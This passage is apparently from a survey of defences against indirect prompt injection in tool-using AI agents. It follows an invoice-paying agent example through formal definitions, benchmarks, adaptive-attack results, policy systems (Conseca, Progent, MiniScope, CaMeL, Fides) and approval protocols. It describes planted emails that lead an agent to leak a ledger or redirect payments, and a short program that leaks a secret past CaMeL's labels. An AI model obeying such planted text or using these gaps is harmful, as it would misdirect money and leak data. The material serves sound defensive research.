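Roles, tokens and most attributes describe who gave authority to whom. Surapani and colleagues call this the delegation graph, and they distinguish it from a provenance graph, which records where content came from and where it can flow. Thursday's email involves these two paths:

```
Delegation:  company → Maria → invoice agent → mail server
Provenance:  employee's message → model's context → email with the ledger
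```

On Tuesday the delegation path is the same, but the provenance path starts with Maria's request. Attenuation, the rule that delegated authority can only shrink, limits the delegation path but not the provenance path. The mail server belongs to both graphs, because the agent has permission to use it and also reads strangers' text from it. A sound decision needs the delegation graph to determine how much authority is available, and the provenance graph to help determine whether a call may use that authority, given the content behind it.

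Outside content can still properly affect what the agent does. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorises an agent to send a report to a partner's contact. A trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, which settles a choice the user's grant left open. A retrieved document then contains an instruction to copy in Bob, which would enlarge the grant. Both texts are relevant to the task, but only the directory should help determine who receives the report.

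They also warn against judging a source's influence by the length of its answer. If a workflow asks a source whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no", a one-word answer can still cause confidential data to leave the company. Someone has to check that the source has the right to approve the release.

### Injection as a failure of authorisation

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, build a formal definition on the idea that security depends on context. Their context for an action contains the user's prompt, the agent's earlier steps, its memory, the state of the outside systems, the sources that are currently authenticated, and a graph of permissions. Two identical actions can differ in this context, and the difference can make one of them a violation. An action is secure if it has four properties:

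| Property | Requirement | How Maria's agent could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The user's goal is permissible and the run as a whole still serves it | It drifts from paying invoices to shopping for software |
| Action alignment | This action serves the goal | It emails the ledger while paying invoices |
| Source authorisation | Instructions come from authenticated sources | It takes the recipient from a stranger's text |
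| Data isolation | Information goes only where permissions allow | It shows Maria's payroll records to a colleague |

Checking these properties requires information that ordinary policies don't have. Siu and colleagues represent it with functions they call oracles, which specify what a checker would need to know without giving a method for finding it out. Three of them are enough to define indirect prompt injection. For an action *a*:

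- I(a) gives the inputs that acted as instructions for the action.
- L(x) gives the sources of an input *x*.
- H(a) is 1 if the action serves the user's goal, and 0 if it doesn't.

An action results from indirect prompt injection when some source of an input in I(a) is unauthenticated and H(a) = 0. Thursday's email meets both conditions. Tuesday's meets neither, because Maria asked for it. The definition also excludes useful outside instructions, such as the oven temperature in an online recipe that a user has asked an agent to follow. That instruction comes from an unauthenticated source but serves the user's goal. Older definitions could label both the recipe and the attack as injections, so a defence based on them would have to either block useful text or let harmful text through.

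The framework can fail to block planted instructions that stay within the user's task. In one of its examples, a user asks an assistant to order ingredients, and text on the recipe site tells it to use a particular payment method. Siu and colleagues count this as a violation, even though the purchase serves the user's goal, because only the user should choose how to pay. But their complete formula for a secure action would allow the purchase. The formula requires H(a) = 1 for every action, and its source condition accepts an unauthenticated source whenever H(a) = 1, so the source condition never blocks an action that meets the first requirement.

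This gap matters for call C because a €4,800 payment to a genuine supplier appears to serve the goal of paying this week's invoices. A better formula would check separately who had the right to choose the account, the amount and the payment method.

Siu and colleagues don't claim that their four properties are complete, and their framework covers only one agent working for one user. They also say it is an open problem to identify which inputs acted as instructions, because a model's inputs influence its output by degrees.

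### Who supplies the cause?

Attribute-based access control allows a company to make the cause of a call an attribute. If the policy had a reliable value for "who asked for this", its inputs for Tuesday's and Thursday's emails would no longer be identical, and it could allow one email and refuse the other. The company needs a component that can supply this value reliably. The model that proposed the call is a poor choice because planted text can influence its answer.

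*ToolFence* (2026) uses a controller outside the model to label each argument in a tool call by its source. A value is labelled "user" if it appears word for word in the user's authenticated request. Otherwise, the label names the tool whose output contained the value or attributes the value to the model. A separate model sees these labels when it judges the call, and is instructed to refuse if uncertain. If Maria types the auditor's address into her request, the address in the call is labelled "user" on Tuesday and "read mail" on Thursday. If she instead tells the agent to find the address in the auditor's last message, it is labelled "read mail" on both days. Planted text can't alter the label, but the label shows only where a value appeared, which isn't enough information to apply the policy.

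Some guardrails try to measure how much the user's request and each piece of outside text influence a proposed action. They remove each one in turn from the model's input and estimate how much less likely the action becomes. If the outside text has more influence than the user's request, the guardrail treats the action as more likely to be an attack.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested whether this signal tracks authorisation. They built 24 cases in which a user authorises an action, such as a transfer to Alice, and made two changes to each:

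1. They moved one necessary value, such as Alice's account number, from the user's request to the result of a legitimate tool. The transfer and its recipient stayed the same.
2. They changed the action to one the user hadn't authorised, such as a transfer to Mallory.

The first change is harmless, yet it made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases with both scoring models. The unauthorised actions still looked more like attacks overall, so the signal contains information about attacks. But on average the harmless change moved the score further than the change in authorisation did. This would be a constant problem for Maria, because her agent has to look up every supplier's account.

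Ahad and colleagues also tested complete guardrails. One of them, AttriGuard, blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its final review was stricter with unauthorised actions, but an automatic stage let 57.5% of them through without that review, compared with 29.2% of the authorised ones. AttriGuard did better in live runs where outside text conflicted with the user's instruction. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 2.9% of runs with the guardrail and 24.3% without it.

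The 24 cases are artificial, and the team reconstructed one influence measure from its published description because they couldn't get the code. The conclusion is still convincing because it follows from how agents use tools. A value can be essential to an action when its source has no right to choose that action, so even a perfect measure of influence would not establish whether the source had authority.

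*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) instead compares where a value came from with where it should have come from. A model receives only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes down the expected calls and names the tools that may supply each sensitive argument. A checker then searches those tools' output for the value. If the plan requires supplier accounts to come from the ledger, call B fails because its account appears only in the email. Call C passes if the plan names the email as the source of the amount. The paper excludes attacks that corrupt the legitimate source and tasks in which the user tells the agent to do what an email says.

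### Would a more resistant model be enough?

All these checks would matter less if models ignored planted instructions. The policy would still return the same answer for identical calls, but almost none of the calls reaching it would be planted, so *q* in the cost formula above would be close to zero. Developers train models to do this, and some models now resist standard attacks well.

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, is a common way to measure this. It simulates an office workspace, a chat service, a travel site and a bank. The agent gets a routine task, such as paying a bill, and encounters instructions that an attacker has planted in its tool results. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task, and whether it completed the attacker's. The benchmark reports how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often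 the attacker succeeds.

Wang and colleagues report that, without a defence, attacks succeeded in 40% of AgentDojo cases against GPT-4o and 17% against GPT-4o mini. The smaller model's lower rate doesn't necessarily mean it resists attacks better, because an attack succeeds only if the agent is competent enough to carry out the attacker's task. Some newer models resist nearly all the prepared attacks, including MiniMax-M2.7 in the MetaPermit tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in Mellafe Zuvic's benchmark, but many attacks still succeed against others.

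These rates are for attacks written before the test, but a real attacker can study a defence and write a new attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules). In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

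Newer results support the same conclusion, including Mellafe Zuvic's finding that rewording an attack can defeat a model that resisted a cruder version. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes tests by Salt Labs on the agent Manus. Manus's protection caught the first planted email, but it flagged a later variant only after the agent had run the code inside. Manus no longer has that flaw, but another variant may also work.

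Filters that look for suspicious text can also interfere with ordinary tasks. Siu and colleagues cite AgentDojo results in which an injection detector reduced successful attacks by 86% but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

Even a very low rate may not be low enough, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

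1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each planted email has a 1% chance of success, 100 emails give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. At 0.1%, the same chance takes 1,000 emails. These figures assume independent attempts, but real attempts aren't fully independent. Resending a failed text may achieve nothing, whereas an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than these figures. Surapani and colleagues argue that a residual rate of a few percent is acceptable for the quality of a text but not for irreversible actions.

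Call C is a different problem because it may not require a planted instruction. A model that perfectly resisted such instructions would still treat everything in an invoice as information, and an inflated invoice contains false information about the amount due. Unless the company has its own record of the amount, the model could still pay €4,800.

Resisting injection still helps. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and M is the most that one success can cost under the agent's permissions, the expected loss from *n* attempts is at most n × p × M. Better training lowers *p*, and tighter permissions lower M. With 1,000 planted emails a year and a success rate of 0.1%, the company should expect one success a year. That success could cost at most €5,000 if the agent can make only one payment per session, but much more if it can make 20.

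Because attackers can raise *p* and nobody can measure it reliably in advance, it's safer to design permissions as though *p* were 1. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) takes this approach, using five attackers of increasing strength. The first is naive, the fourth adapts after each failure, and the fifth has a model that obeys every planted instruction, tries every available attack and floods the human approver with requests. The defence succeeds only if every call that changes anything outside the agent stays within what the user's request authorises. It assumes that the policy, the tools and the channel for human approval are sound, and it treats the user's request as the only trusted statement of what she wants.

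## Can the user's task or approval set the agent's permissions?

If Maria's request is the only trusted statement of what she wants, software could use it to derive new permissions for the agent for each task. Tuesday's permissions would then allow one email to the auditor and Thursday's would allow none, whereas an ordinary policy would have to allow both emails or block both.

Permissions derived this way form the agent's grant for that task. How far the company can trust the grant depends on who writes it and what the writer has read. A writer that has read the planted invoice may add the attacker's account to the grant.

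### Writing the policy before the agent reads anything

The simplest precaution is to write the policy once, before the agent opens any email. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe a system from Google called Conseca that works this way:

1. The user sends a request. A language model receives it, along with the tools' documentation and some trusted context that the developer has selected in advance.
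2. The model writes a policy that lists which tools the agent may use and what their arguments must look like. It adds a reason for each rule in plain language, so that a person can check it.
3. The agent starts work and reads whatever it needs, including untrusted text.
4. Before each action, ordinary code compares the action with the policy. If it refuses, the agent gets the reason and can try something else.

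In one example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to answer her urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send mail only from her account, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting anything.

The policy writer isn't given the contents of emails or files, so instructions planted there can't change the policy. But the developer has to choose the trusted context well. In the prototype, the trusted context included email addresses and the names of files and folders. Tsai and Bagdasarian concede that even an email address could contain instructions. Instructions would be easier to hide in a file name if the agent saves attachments under the names their senders chose.

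Conseca's developers tested it on 20 office tasks that they wrote. The agent completed an average of 12.0 tasks with Conseca and 14.0 with no policy. It completed 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. Some tasks failed because Conseca blocked a step that wasn't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file for a summary, and the agent couldn't find another way to continue.

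The security test used a single planted email, which told the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user asked the agent to "perform the tasks in urgent emails". One planted email can't establish a success rate, and Tsai and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary.

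In that one exception, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in her mail. Conseca can't write a precise policy for this kind of request because the policy writer hasn't read the mail and can't predict which actions to allow.

### Updating the policy during the task

Progent handles such requests by changing the policy as the agent works. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

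1. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. It allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. The agent finds the email, which asks for a summary of the user's recent mail on Slack, a workplace chat service.
3. The policy model proposes an update that also allows reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack.
4. The agent learns the user's Slack name, and the policy model proposes limiting posts to that name.
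5. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. If this misleads the policy model, it proposes allowing outgoing email.

An SMT solver, which is a program that tests whether logical conditions can all hold at once, checks each proposal. It looks for any tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one wouldn't. If no such call exists, then

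allowed(new policy) ⊆ allowed(old policy)

and Progent applies the update automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval. The limit on Slack posts in step 4 passes automatically, while the proposals in steps 3 and 5 both need approval. The solver can't tell that one of them is useful and the other is an attack, so this is left to the approver.

Progent's policy model starts with only trusted text but later reads untrusted tool results. As a precaution, it has to decide whether a call could justify a policy update before it receives the call's result.

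With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. In these runs, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the improvement came from the policies the model wrote and not from the rule against unapproved expansion. On AgentDojo, the first policy without updates reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

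*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that text planted in a tool result may lead Progent's updates to relax its restrictions. The May 2026 version of Progent requires an approval before an update can relax them, but a company that turns on automatic approval is still exposed.

### Starting from the agent's plan

According to Zhou and Zhang, MiniScope selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan for carrying out the user's request. A proxy holds the credentials and forwards the agent's requests during the session, so the agent never receives a reusable credential.

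*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes how MiniScope selects permissions. MiniScope orders them by which OAuth scopes contain others. For example, a scope for reading and sending mail contains one for reading alone. It then uses integer programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the set that minimises an objective function, and asks the user to approve that set.

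An optimiser chooses the permissions, but a language model writes the plan, so the permissions can depend on what that model has read. Suppose Maria's agent plans its work after opening the planted invoice, and the plan includes call D, the email that leaks the ledger. The smallest set of permissions for that plan includes sending mail. Only Maria could notice the problem, when MiniScope asks for her approval.

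MiniScope can't distinguish call A from call B because it uses OAuth scopes, which don't restrict the account or the amount. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, which authorises only the specific operations and arguments implied by the user's task. In the paper's own tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call. Surapani and colleagues caution that it can be ambiguous which operations a task implies, and that a manipulated prompt may imply more than the user intended.

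A plan may not have a single smallest set of permissions. Google publishes the scopes for every method of 517 APIs, and where a method has several, any one of them is enough. Suppose one scope lets an agent read all of Maria's mail, and another lets it read and send mail from a single folder. Each allows something the other doesn't, so if either is enough for the task, someone has to decide which is worse. MiniScope uses a cost model to decide, but *Incomparable Minima* notes that MiniScope's paper doesn't discuss whether the best answer is unique.

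### Narrowing a standing policy for one request

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) keeps the company's standing policy and adds a temporary limit for each request. A gateway between the agent and its tools turns the user's message into a short-lived certificate. The certificate records what kinds of action the user asked for, which resources those actions may affect, how large the effect may be, and when it expires. The gateway hides tools that the certificate doesn't cover and checks the arguments of every call.

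Fixed rules, a language model or both can write the certificate, but only from the authenticated user message and trusted details about it. Attachments, tool results and the agent's earlier replies are excluded. The certificate can only narrow the standing policy, so a badly written one can't give the agent rights that the company withheld, though it can still allow more than the user asked for.

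In the main test, three open models wrote certificates and proposed tool calls for 34 invented tasks, with three runs of each. The results were mixed:

| Type of trial | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 198 with an attack or an ambiguous request | No unsafe action completed, but 40 unsafe drafts accepted for review |
| 108 with a legitimate request | None completed without review; 36 produced a draft for review |

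In 24 of the 40 unsafe drafts, the agent had inflated an amount and the certificate's limit was missing or too weak to stop it. Call C has the same fault. No unsafe actions were completed, but this is weak evidence that the certificates work, because the underlying gateway already holds risky changes for review. In a separate check of 176 simpler cases, the gateway completed no unsafe actions without certificates either.

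The poor results on legitimate requests came mostly from malformed tool calls, which the model produced in 67 of the 108 trials, rather than from excessive caution. But safety and usefulness also conflicted. When Zhu and Wang applied stricter checks to the recorded runs, the unsafe drafts disappeared, but the share of legitimate requests that produced a draft fell from 33.3% to 13.9%.

In a related test, the same models identified the kind of action a user wanted in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact resources in only 18% to 58%. A model can easily infer that Maria wants payments made, but it is much harder to infer which accounts they should go to.

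### Maria's sentence as a policy

"Pay this week's invoices" doesn't name a supplier, an account or an amount. From that sentence and the tool descriptions, a policy writer can work out that the agent needs to read mail, look up suppliers and pay accounts, and that it doesn't need to send mail. The rule for payments depends on what else the writer knows:

| Call | Payments to any account | Payments to ledger accounts | Payments to ledger accounts of the recorded amount |
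|---|---|---|---|
| A: €1,200 to a listed supplier | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| B: €1,200 to a new account | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| C: €4,800 to a listed supplier | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| D: ledger to an outside address | Deny | Deny | Deny |

A policy derived from the request alone stops only call D. To stop B and C, the policy must also use the company's records, which a developer could supply to Conseca as trusted context. Deriving the policy from the request saves someone from writing a new one for every task, but the finance department still has to keep the ledger correct.

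Progent could start with the first of these payment rules and narrow it once the agent has looked up the suppliers. But if the agent opens the planted email first, the email could lead the policy model to limit payments to the attacker's account. Every call the new policy allows was already allowed, so the solver treats the update as a narrowing. Progent then applies it without asking, so call B succeeds and call A fails.

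Progent addresses this by letting a company add fixed rules that no generated policy can override, such as a ban on paying accounts outside the ledger. Shi and colleagues say it does not cover attacks that stay within the least privilege the task needs. Call C is such an attack unless the policy also checks the amount.

### When the next step is in someone's email

Maria can't list the payments in advance because she hasn't read the invoices. The agent has to read text from outsiders to find out what to do, so they can influence what it then asks permission for. In Progent's example, Alice's to-do list and the attacker's instruction both arrive in emails, and both lead to a request for more authority.

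One way to deal with this is to set an upper limit on the agent's authority in advance. In CapScope, the coding-agent design in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), the host sets a limit for the whole task based on a prediction of what the task will require. It does this before any repository text or tool output is available, and any sub-agents get their authority from within that limit. Legitimate work stops if the prediction is too low, and an attacker can use the extra authority if it is too high.

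Permissions can also be granted in stages. Zhou and Zhang suggest first authorising the agent to explore within limits, then using what it learns to find a plan within its existing authority, and asking separately for any further permissions. Zhu and Wang apply this to a user who wants an agent to find duplicate records, show them to her and delete the one she chooses. The first certificate covers only searching and displaying. The gateway issues a second one for the deletion after she picks a record.

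Maria's agent could likewise begin with permission to read mail and the ledger, and produce a list of proposed payments. A planted email could still corrupt the list, but the agent couldn't yet pay anyone or send the ledger anywhere. Ordinary code could check each entry against the ledger before the payment stage begins.

### Choosing a plan within the grant

Before asking for more authority, an agent can look for a way to do the job with what it has. Zhou and Zhang express this as a rule for choosing a plan π:

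π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

Here g is the goal, and Π_q(g) is the set of candidate plans that achieve it to a required standard q. A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs, and G is the set available under the current grant.

Suppose G lets Maria's agent read mail, look up suppliers and pay accounts in the ledger. One plan is to take each supplier's account from the ledger. Another is to email every supplier and ask for its bank details. The second plan needs permission to send mail, which isn't in G, so the agent should choose the first. MiniScope, by contrast, minimises the permissions for a plan the agent has already chosen. If the agent chose to email the suppliers, MiniScope would correctly find that this plan needs permission to send mail, although the task doesn't require it.

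If several plans fit, Zhou and Zhang would compare how much access and disclosure each involves, what it costs and how much of the user's time it takes. If none fits, the agent can propose a specific change to the grant, offer a more limited result or ask the user what she meant.

An email settles a choice that the grant left open if the resulting call was already in G before the agent read the email. Under this rule, any other call based on the email would enlarge the grant. For example, the agent can use an invoice from a listed supplier to decide whom to pay this week, because the grant already covers a payment to that supplier. If the invoice gives a new bank account, using that account would enlarge the grant.

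Call B fails this test, but call C passes because the grant covers payments to that supplier. Choices within the grant therefore also need suitable evidence. The company's own record of an order is good evidence of the amount due, but a dishonest supplier's invoice isn't.

A user can also decide in advance to follow someone else's instructions within limits. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user permits an agent to follow a manager's task list for a limited set of actions. The same approach would work for Alice's to-do list. The user could authorise the agent to read her mail and post to her own Slack account as the list directs, but an instruction to forward her inbox would still not be authorised.

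### What an approval must cover

Some tasks do need a larger grant. A genuine supplier may have changed banks, for example, and someone with the right to do so has to approve the new account. The approval should apply only to what that person saw and agreed to, so the system has to tie it to several details:

- **Operation:** permission to make a payment must not also allow the agent to edit the ledger.
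- **Arguments:** the account and amount must be fixed, or the agent could show Maria one payment and make another.
- **Expiry:** an approval given on Monday must not authorise a second payment on Friday.
- **Policy version:** if the finance department removes a supplier after Maria approves a payment, the old approval should no longer be enough.

Zhu and Wang's design ties a certificate to the request, the user, an expiry time and the versions of the policy and the tool list. Their prototype implements expiry and ties each certificate to a user and a credential, but it doesn't yet check the versions.

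Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, use cryptography to tie an approval to a single operation. SUDP stands for Secret-Use Delegation Protocol. It adds a custodian, which is software that stores the credential in encrypted form and uses it on the user's behalf. For one of Maria's payments, it would work like this:

1. The agent proposes the payment in a canonical form, meaning that there is only one way to write the same account, amount and other details.
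2. The custodian supplies a fresh value, so that nobody can reuse an old approval.
3. Maria reviews the payment on her own device and confirms it with an authenticator, such as a passkey. Her device signs a hash of the payment together with the fresh value.
4. The device sends the signed approval to the custodian with a key that unlocks the stored credential.
5. The custodian checks that the approval matches the payment, unlocks the credential and makes the payment. The agent receives only the result.

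If the agent changes the account after Maria has approved the payment, the hash no longer matches and the custodian refuses the payment. The agent can't keep the credential for later because it never receives it. A company could also include the policy version in the description of the payment, so the custodian would detect an outdated approval.

Yu and colleagues define seven security properties and prove that SUDP has six of them under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, which requires special hardware, protects the secret from someone who can read the custodian's memory while it is working. The protocol adds less than a millisecond to each call, not counting the time Maria takes to read the request.

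Banks already use something similar when a customer confirms a payment in an app. Yu and colleagues regard this as the closest earlier method, but it assumes the customer deals directly with trusted software, whereas here an untrusted agent proposes the payment.

SUDP ensures that the custodian carries out what Maria approved, but she can still approve the wrong thing. For call B, her device would show a plausible amount and an unfamiliar account number. If she confirms it, the custodian will pay the attacker. A warning that the account isn't in the ledger would help her more than the number alone. Zhou and Zhang similarly recommend that an approval request explain what extra access approval would give and whether a less intrusive alternative exists.

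### Consent fatigue

If Maria has 40 invoices and the system asks about each one, she will probably stop reading the requests. Nearly all of them are legitimate, so approving without reading almost always turns out well, and the rare attack looks much like the rest. The attackers in NIST's post exploited this consent fatigue by sending login prompts until the victim approved one. Tsai and Bagdasarian likewise warn that manual confirmation can lead tired users to grant too much.

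An attacker can also cause this fatigue deliberately by producing plausible drafts and confirmation requests, which Zhu and Wang list as a threat. They therefore count an unsafe draft as a failure even though nothing has happened yet. Stopping each of the 40 drafts in their test would have depended on a reviewer noticing the problem.

Fewer and clearer requests should help. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates were expansions that would have needed approval. But one task can involve many updates. If a task had ten, and expansions occurred independently at that rate, the chance of at least one approval request would be 46%:

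1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46

The tests also allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task, which removed one common reason to ask for approval. A company that restricts what its agents may read should expect more requests.

Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related operations into one clearly limited request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. Maria's grant already covers payments that match the ledger's accounts and amounts, so the agent needn't ask about them. It could put the exceptions in one list at the end, with the reason for each. She might then see two requests a week instead of 40, and both would need a decision from her.

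### A second model as approver

Companies could also have another language model handle approvals. A model doesn't get tired, can answer at any hour, and can apply the same instructions to every request. The host can restrict what the model reads, for instance to the user's request and the proposed call. Janus, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, applies the user's standing rules first and passes any undecided calls to a permission assistant, which can consult the user. SUDP allows the approver to be an agent if someone else has delegated authority to it.

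The best support for the idea comes from the MetaPermit tests, in which a model's judgements helped block nearly all attacks, though the agent completed fewer tasks as a result.

Zhu and Wang's results are a reason for caution. They gave three models 55 requests each and asked them to identify the limits the user had set and to decide whether the system should act immediately or hold the request for review. GPT-OSS-120B was the best of the three at identifying the user's limits, but it recommended immediate action for 85.71% of the high-risk requests. Llama-3.3-70B did so for 42.86%, and Qwen3-Next-80B for none. The test measured how models classify requests, not how well they resist an attacker when acting as approvers. It still shows that a model can understand a request fairly well and misjudge when it needs review.

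The approving model also needs evidence to judge whether a supplier has really changed banks. If it reads the supplier's email, an attacker can write that email to mislead both models. If it doesn't, it can establish only that the account is new, which ordinary code can already check in the ledger.

A model's approval also carries only the authority that someone has given the model. If Maria's company lets a model approve payments of up to €500 to new accounts, it has in effect added those payments to the grant. The company should assume that an attacker will sometimes get one of these payments, and cap their total accordingly.

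It is safer to let the model refuse tool calls or refer them to a person, who can phone the supplier, and to let it approve a call only if the company could afford the loss should the approval be wrong.

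## Can permission depend on where the data came from?

A grant derived from Maria's request limits what her agent may do, but it doesn't record whether the account in a proposed payment came from the ledger or from a stranger's email. Information-flow control keeps that record. Software labels each value when it enters the system, carries the label through every later computation, and checks it before an action. Researchers have studied the method since the 1970s, often to stop secrets leaking, but it can also stop untrusted text from influencing a payment.

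### Labels and the rule for a call

An integrity label marks how far the system trusts a value's sources to influence actions. The simplest scheme has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use this scheme in Fides, an agent design from Microsoft. Trusted data may flow into places that accept untrusted data, but not the reverse, which they write as T ⊑ U. When a program computes z from x and y, z takes the lower integrity of the two:

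label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y), where T ⊔ U = U

A single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. A finer scheme lists everyone who could have written to a value, and the list for a result computed from two values gets everyone on either list.

A tool call has several labels. The decision to make the call takes its label from everything in the model's context at that moment, and each argument has a label of its own. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, state the rule formally. If the decision has label ℓ₀ and the arguments have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the host allows the call only when:

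ℓ₀ ⊑ π₀, and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i

Here π₀ is the lowest integrity the policy allows for the decision, and πᵢ is the lowest it allows for argument i. The company could require T for a payment's account and amount but accept U for the reference text.

Confidentiality labels work similarly. Each value has a list of permitted readers, and a value computed from two documents keeps only the readers who appear on both lists. Kolluri and colleagues allow a call that sends data out only if the decision to make it is trusted or every recipient is a permitted reader.

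This rule can distinguish between the two identical emails to the auditor. Maria's request led to Tuesday's email, so the decision to send it is trusted. The decision to send Thursday's email is untrusted because it came from the employee's message, so the host refuses that email unless the auditor's address is on the ledger's list of readers.

### Calls A to D under the rule

If Maria's agent reads her mail in the usual way, the planted email becomes part of its context and every later decision is untrusted. The host then refuses call A along with the other three. When Costa and colleagues tested an ordinary agent using GPT-4o on AgentDojo's banking tasks, it completed 98.8% of them without label checks and 37.5% with them.

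The model therefore has to plan without reading the mail. Suppose it sees only Maria's request and the ledger, and the payment tool requires T for the decision, the account and the amount:

| Call | Decision | Account or address | Amount or content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: €1,200 to a listed supplier | T, Maria's request | T, ledger | T, ledger | Allow |
| B: €1,200 to a new account | T, Maria's request | U, email | T, ledger | Refuse |
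| C: €4,800 to a listed supplier | T, Maria's request | T, ledger | U, email | Refuse |
| D: ledger to an outside address | U, email | U, email | T, ledger | Refuse |

The rule blocks call C even if the correct amount is unknown. But it would also block payment of a genuine electricity bill, because that amount comes from an email too.

Whether call A passes depends on how the agent found the supplier. If the plan starts from the ledger's own list of what the company owes, every label is T. If the agent instead looks up a supplier named in an email, the email determines which ledger entry comes back. Fides gives a tool's result the combined label of the tool's inputs, so the account and amount become untrusted, even though they are correct, and the host refuses A. To pay the invoice, the company needs either a plan that starts from the ledger or an authorised exception to the rule.

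### Planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes its parts. For Maria's request they could work like this:

1. The planning model receives her request and the tool descriptions, but no mail. It writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python.
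2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. When the program reads an email, the interpreter tags the text with its source and permitted readers.
3. When the program needs a fact from the email, the interpreter passes the text to a second model that has no tools. The answer goes into a variable, and the planning model never sees it.
4. The interpreter gives each computed value the tags of the values it came from.
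5. Before each tool call, a policy function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

The program might be:

```
for mail in read_mail("this week"):
    supplier = ask_reader("Which supplier sent this bill?", mail)
    entry = look_up_supplier(supplier)
    pay(entry.account, entry.amount)
```

Planted text can change the value of `supplier`, but it can't add a line to the program. Call D never arises because no line sends mail. Call B could arise only if the planning model had written a program that took the account from the email, and the policy could then refuse it because of the account's tag. (CaMeL's designers call these tags "capabilities", but they are labels on values and don't give anyone the right to use a resource.)

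Separating the two models isn't enough without the tags. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has private notes and replies to an email. Planted text gets the reading model to quote the notes in its answer, and the plan then sends that answer. With tags, the interpreter marks the answer as private and blocks the email, whatever the reading model does. The refusal can still leak information if an attacker can see the arguments of blocked requests, so a company should be careful about who can read its denial logs. Showing only the name of the blocked tool is harmless.

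Work that passes between agents needs the same separation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how instructions planted in a database can cross from one agent to another. Zhou and Zhang's survey includes an extension called multi-CaMeL, which sends trusted instructions and tool data through separate channels. The receiving agent's planning model therefore never reads the data as instructions.

### Hiding values from the planner

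A CaMeL program is complete before the agent has read anything, whereas Fides lets the model choose one step at a time and react to what it finds. After each tool call, the host compares the label of every returned field with the label of the planner's context. It shows the planner any field that wouldn't lower the context's integrity and replaces the others with variable names. The planner can pass a variable to another tool without seeing its contents.

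If the planner needs to know what is in a variable, it has two options:

- It can put a question to a separate model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, and the host can force it into a fixed format, such as yes or no.
- It can inspect the variable, which adds the contents to its context. The context then becomes untrusted, and the host refuses any later call that needs a trusted decision.

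Fides can also record the format of an answer in its label. A policy can accept an untrusted yes or no but refuse untrusted free text, because one bit cannot carry an instruction. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to create a calendar event if any recent email requests a meeting. The planner uses a yes/no answer to decide whether to continue. A second question extracts the date and the participants, which go to the calendar tool without entering the planner's context.

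Fides gives a guarantee called explicit secrecy, which covers secrets that the agent copies or computes with directly. It doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter guarantee would essentially forbid the agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret.

### What a proof can guarantee

Indirect leaks are easy to overlook. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's interpreter misses one that researchers first described in the 1970s. It works in a program like this:

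```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("outsider", "rich!")
```

If the balance is high, the fourth line changes nothing. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program assigns a value to it, so `rich` is still labelled public and the email goes out, even though `rich` now reveals the balance.

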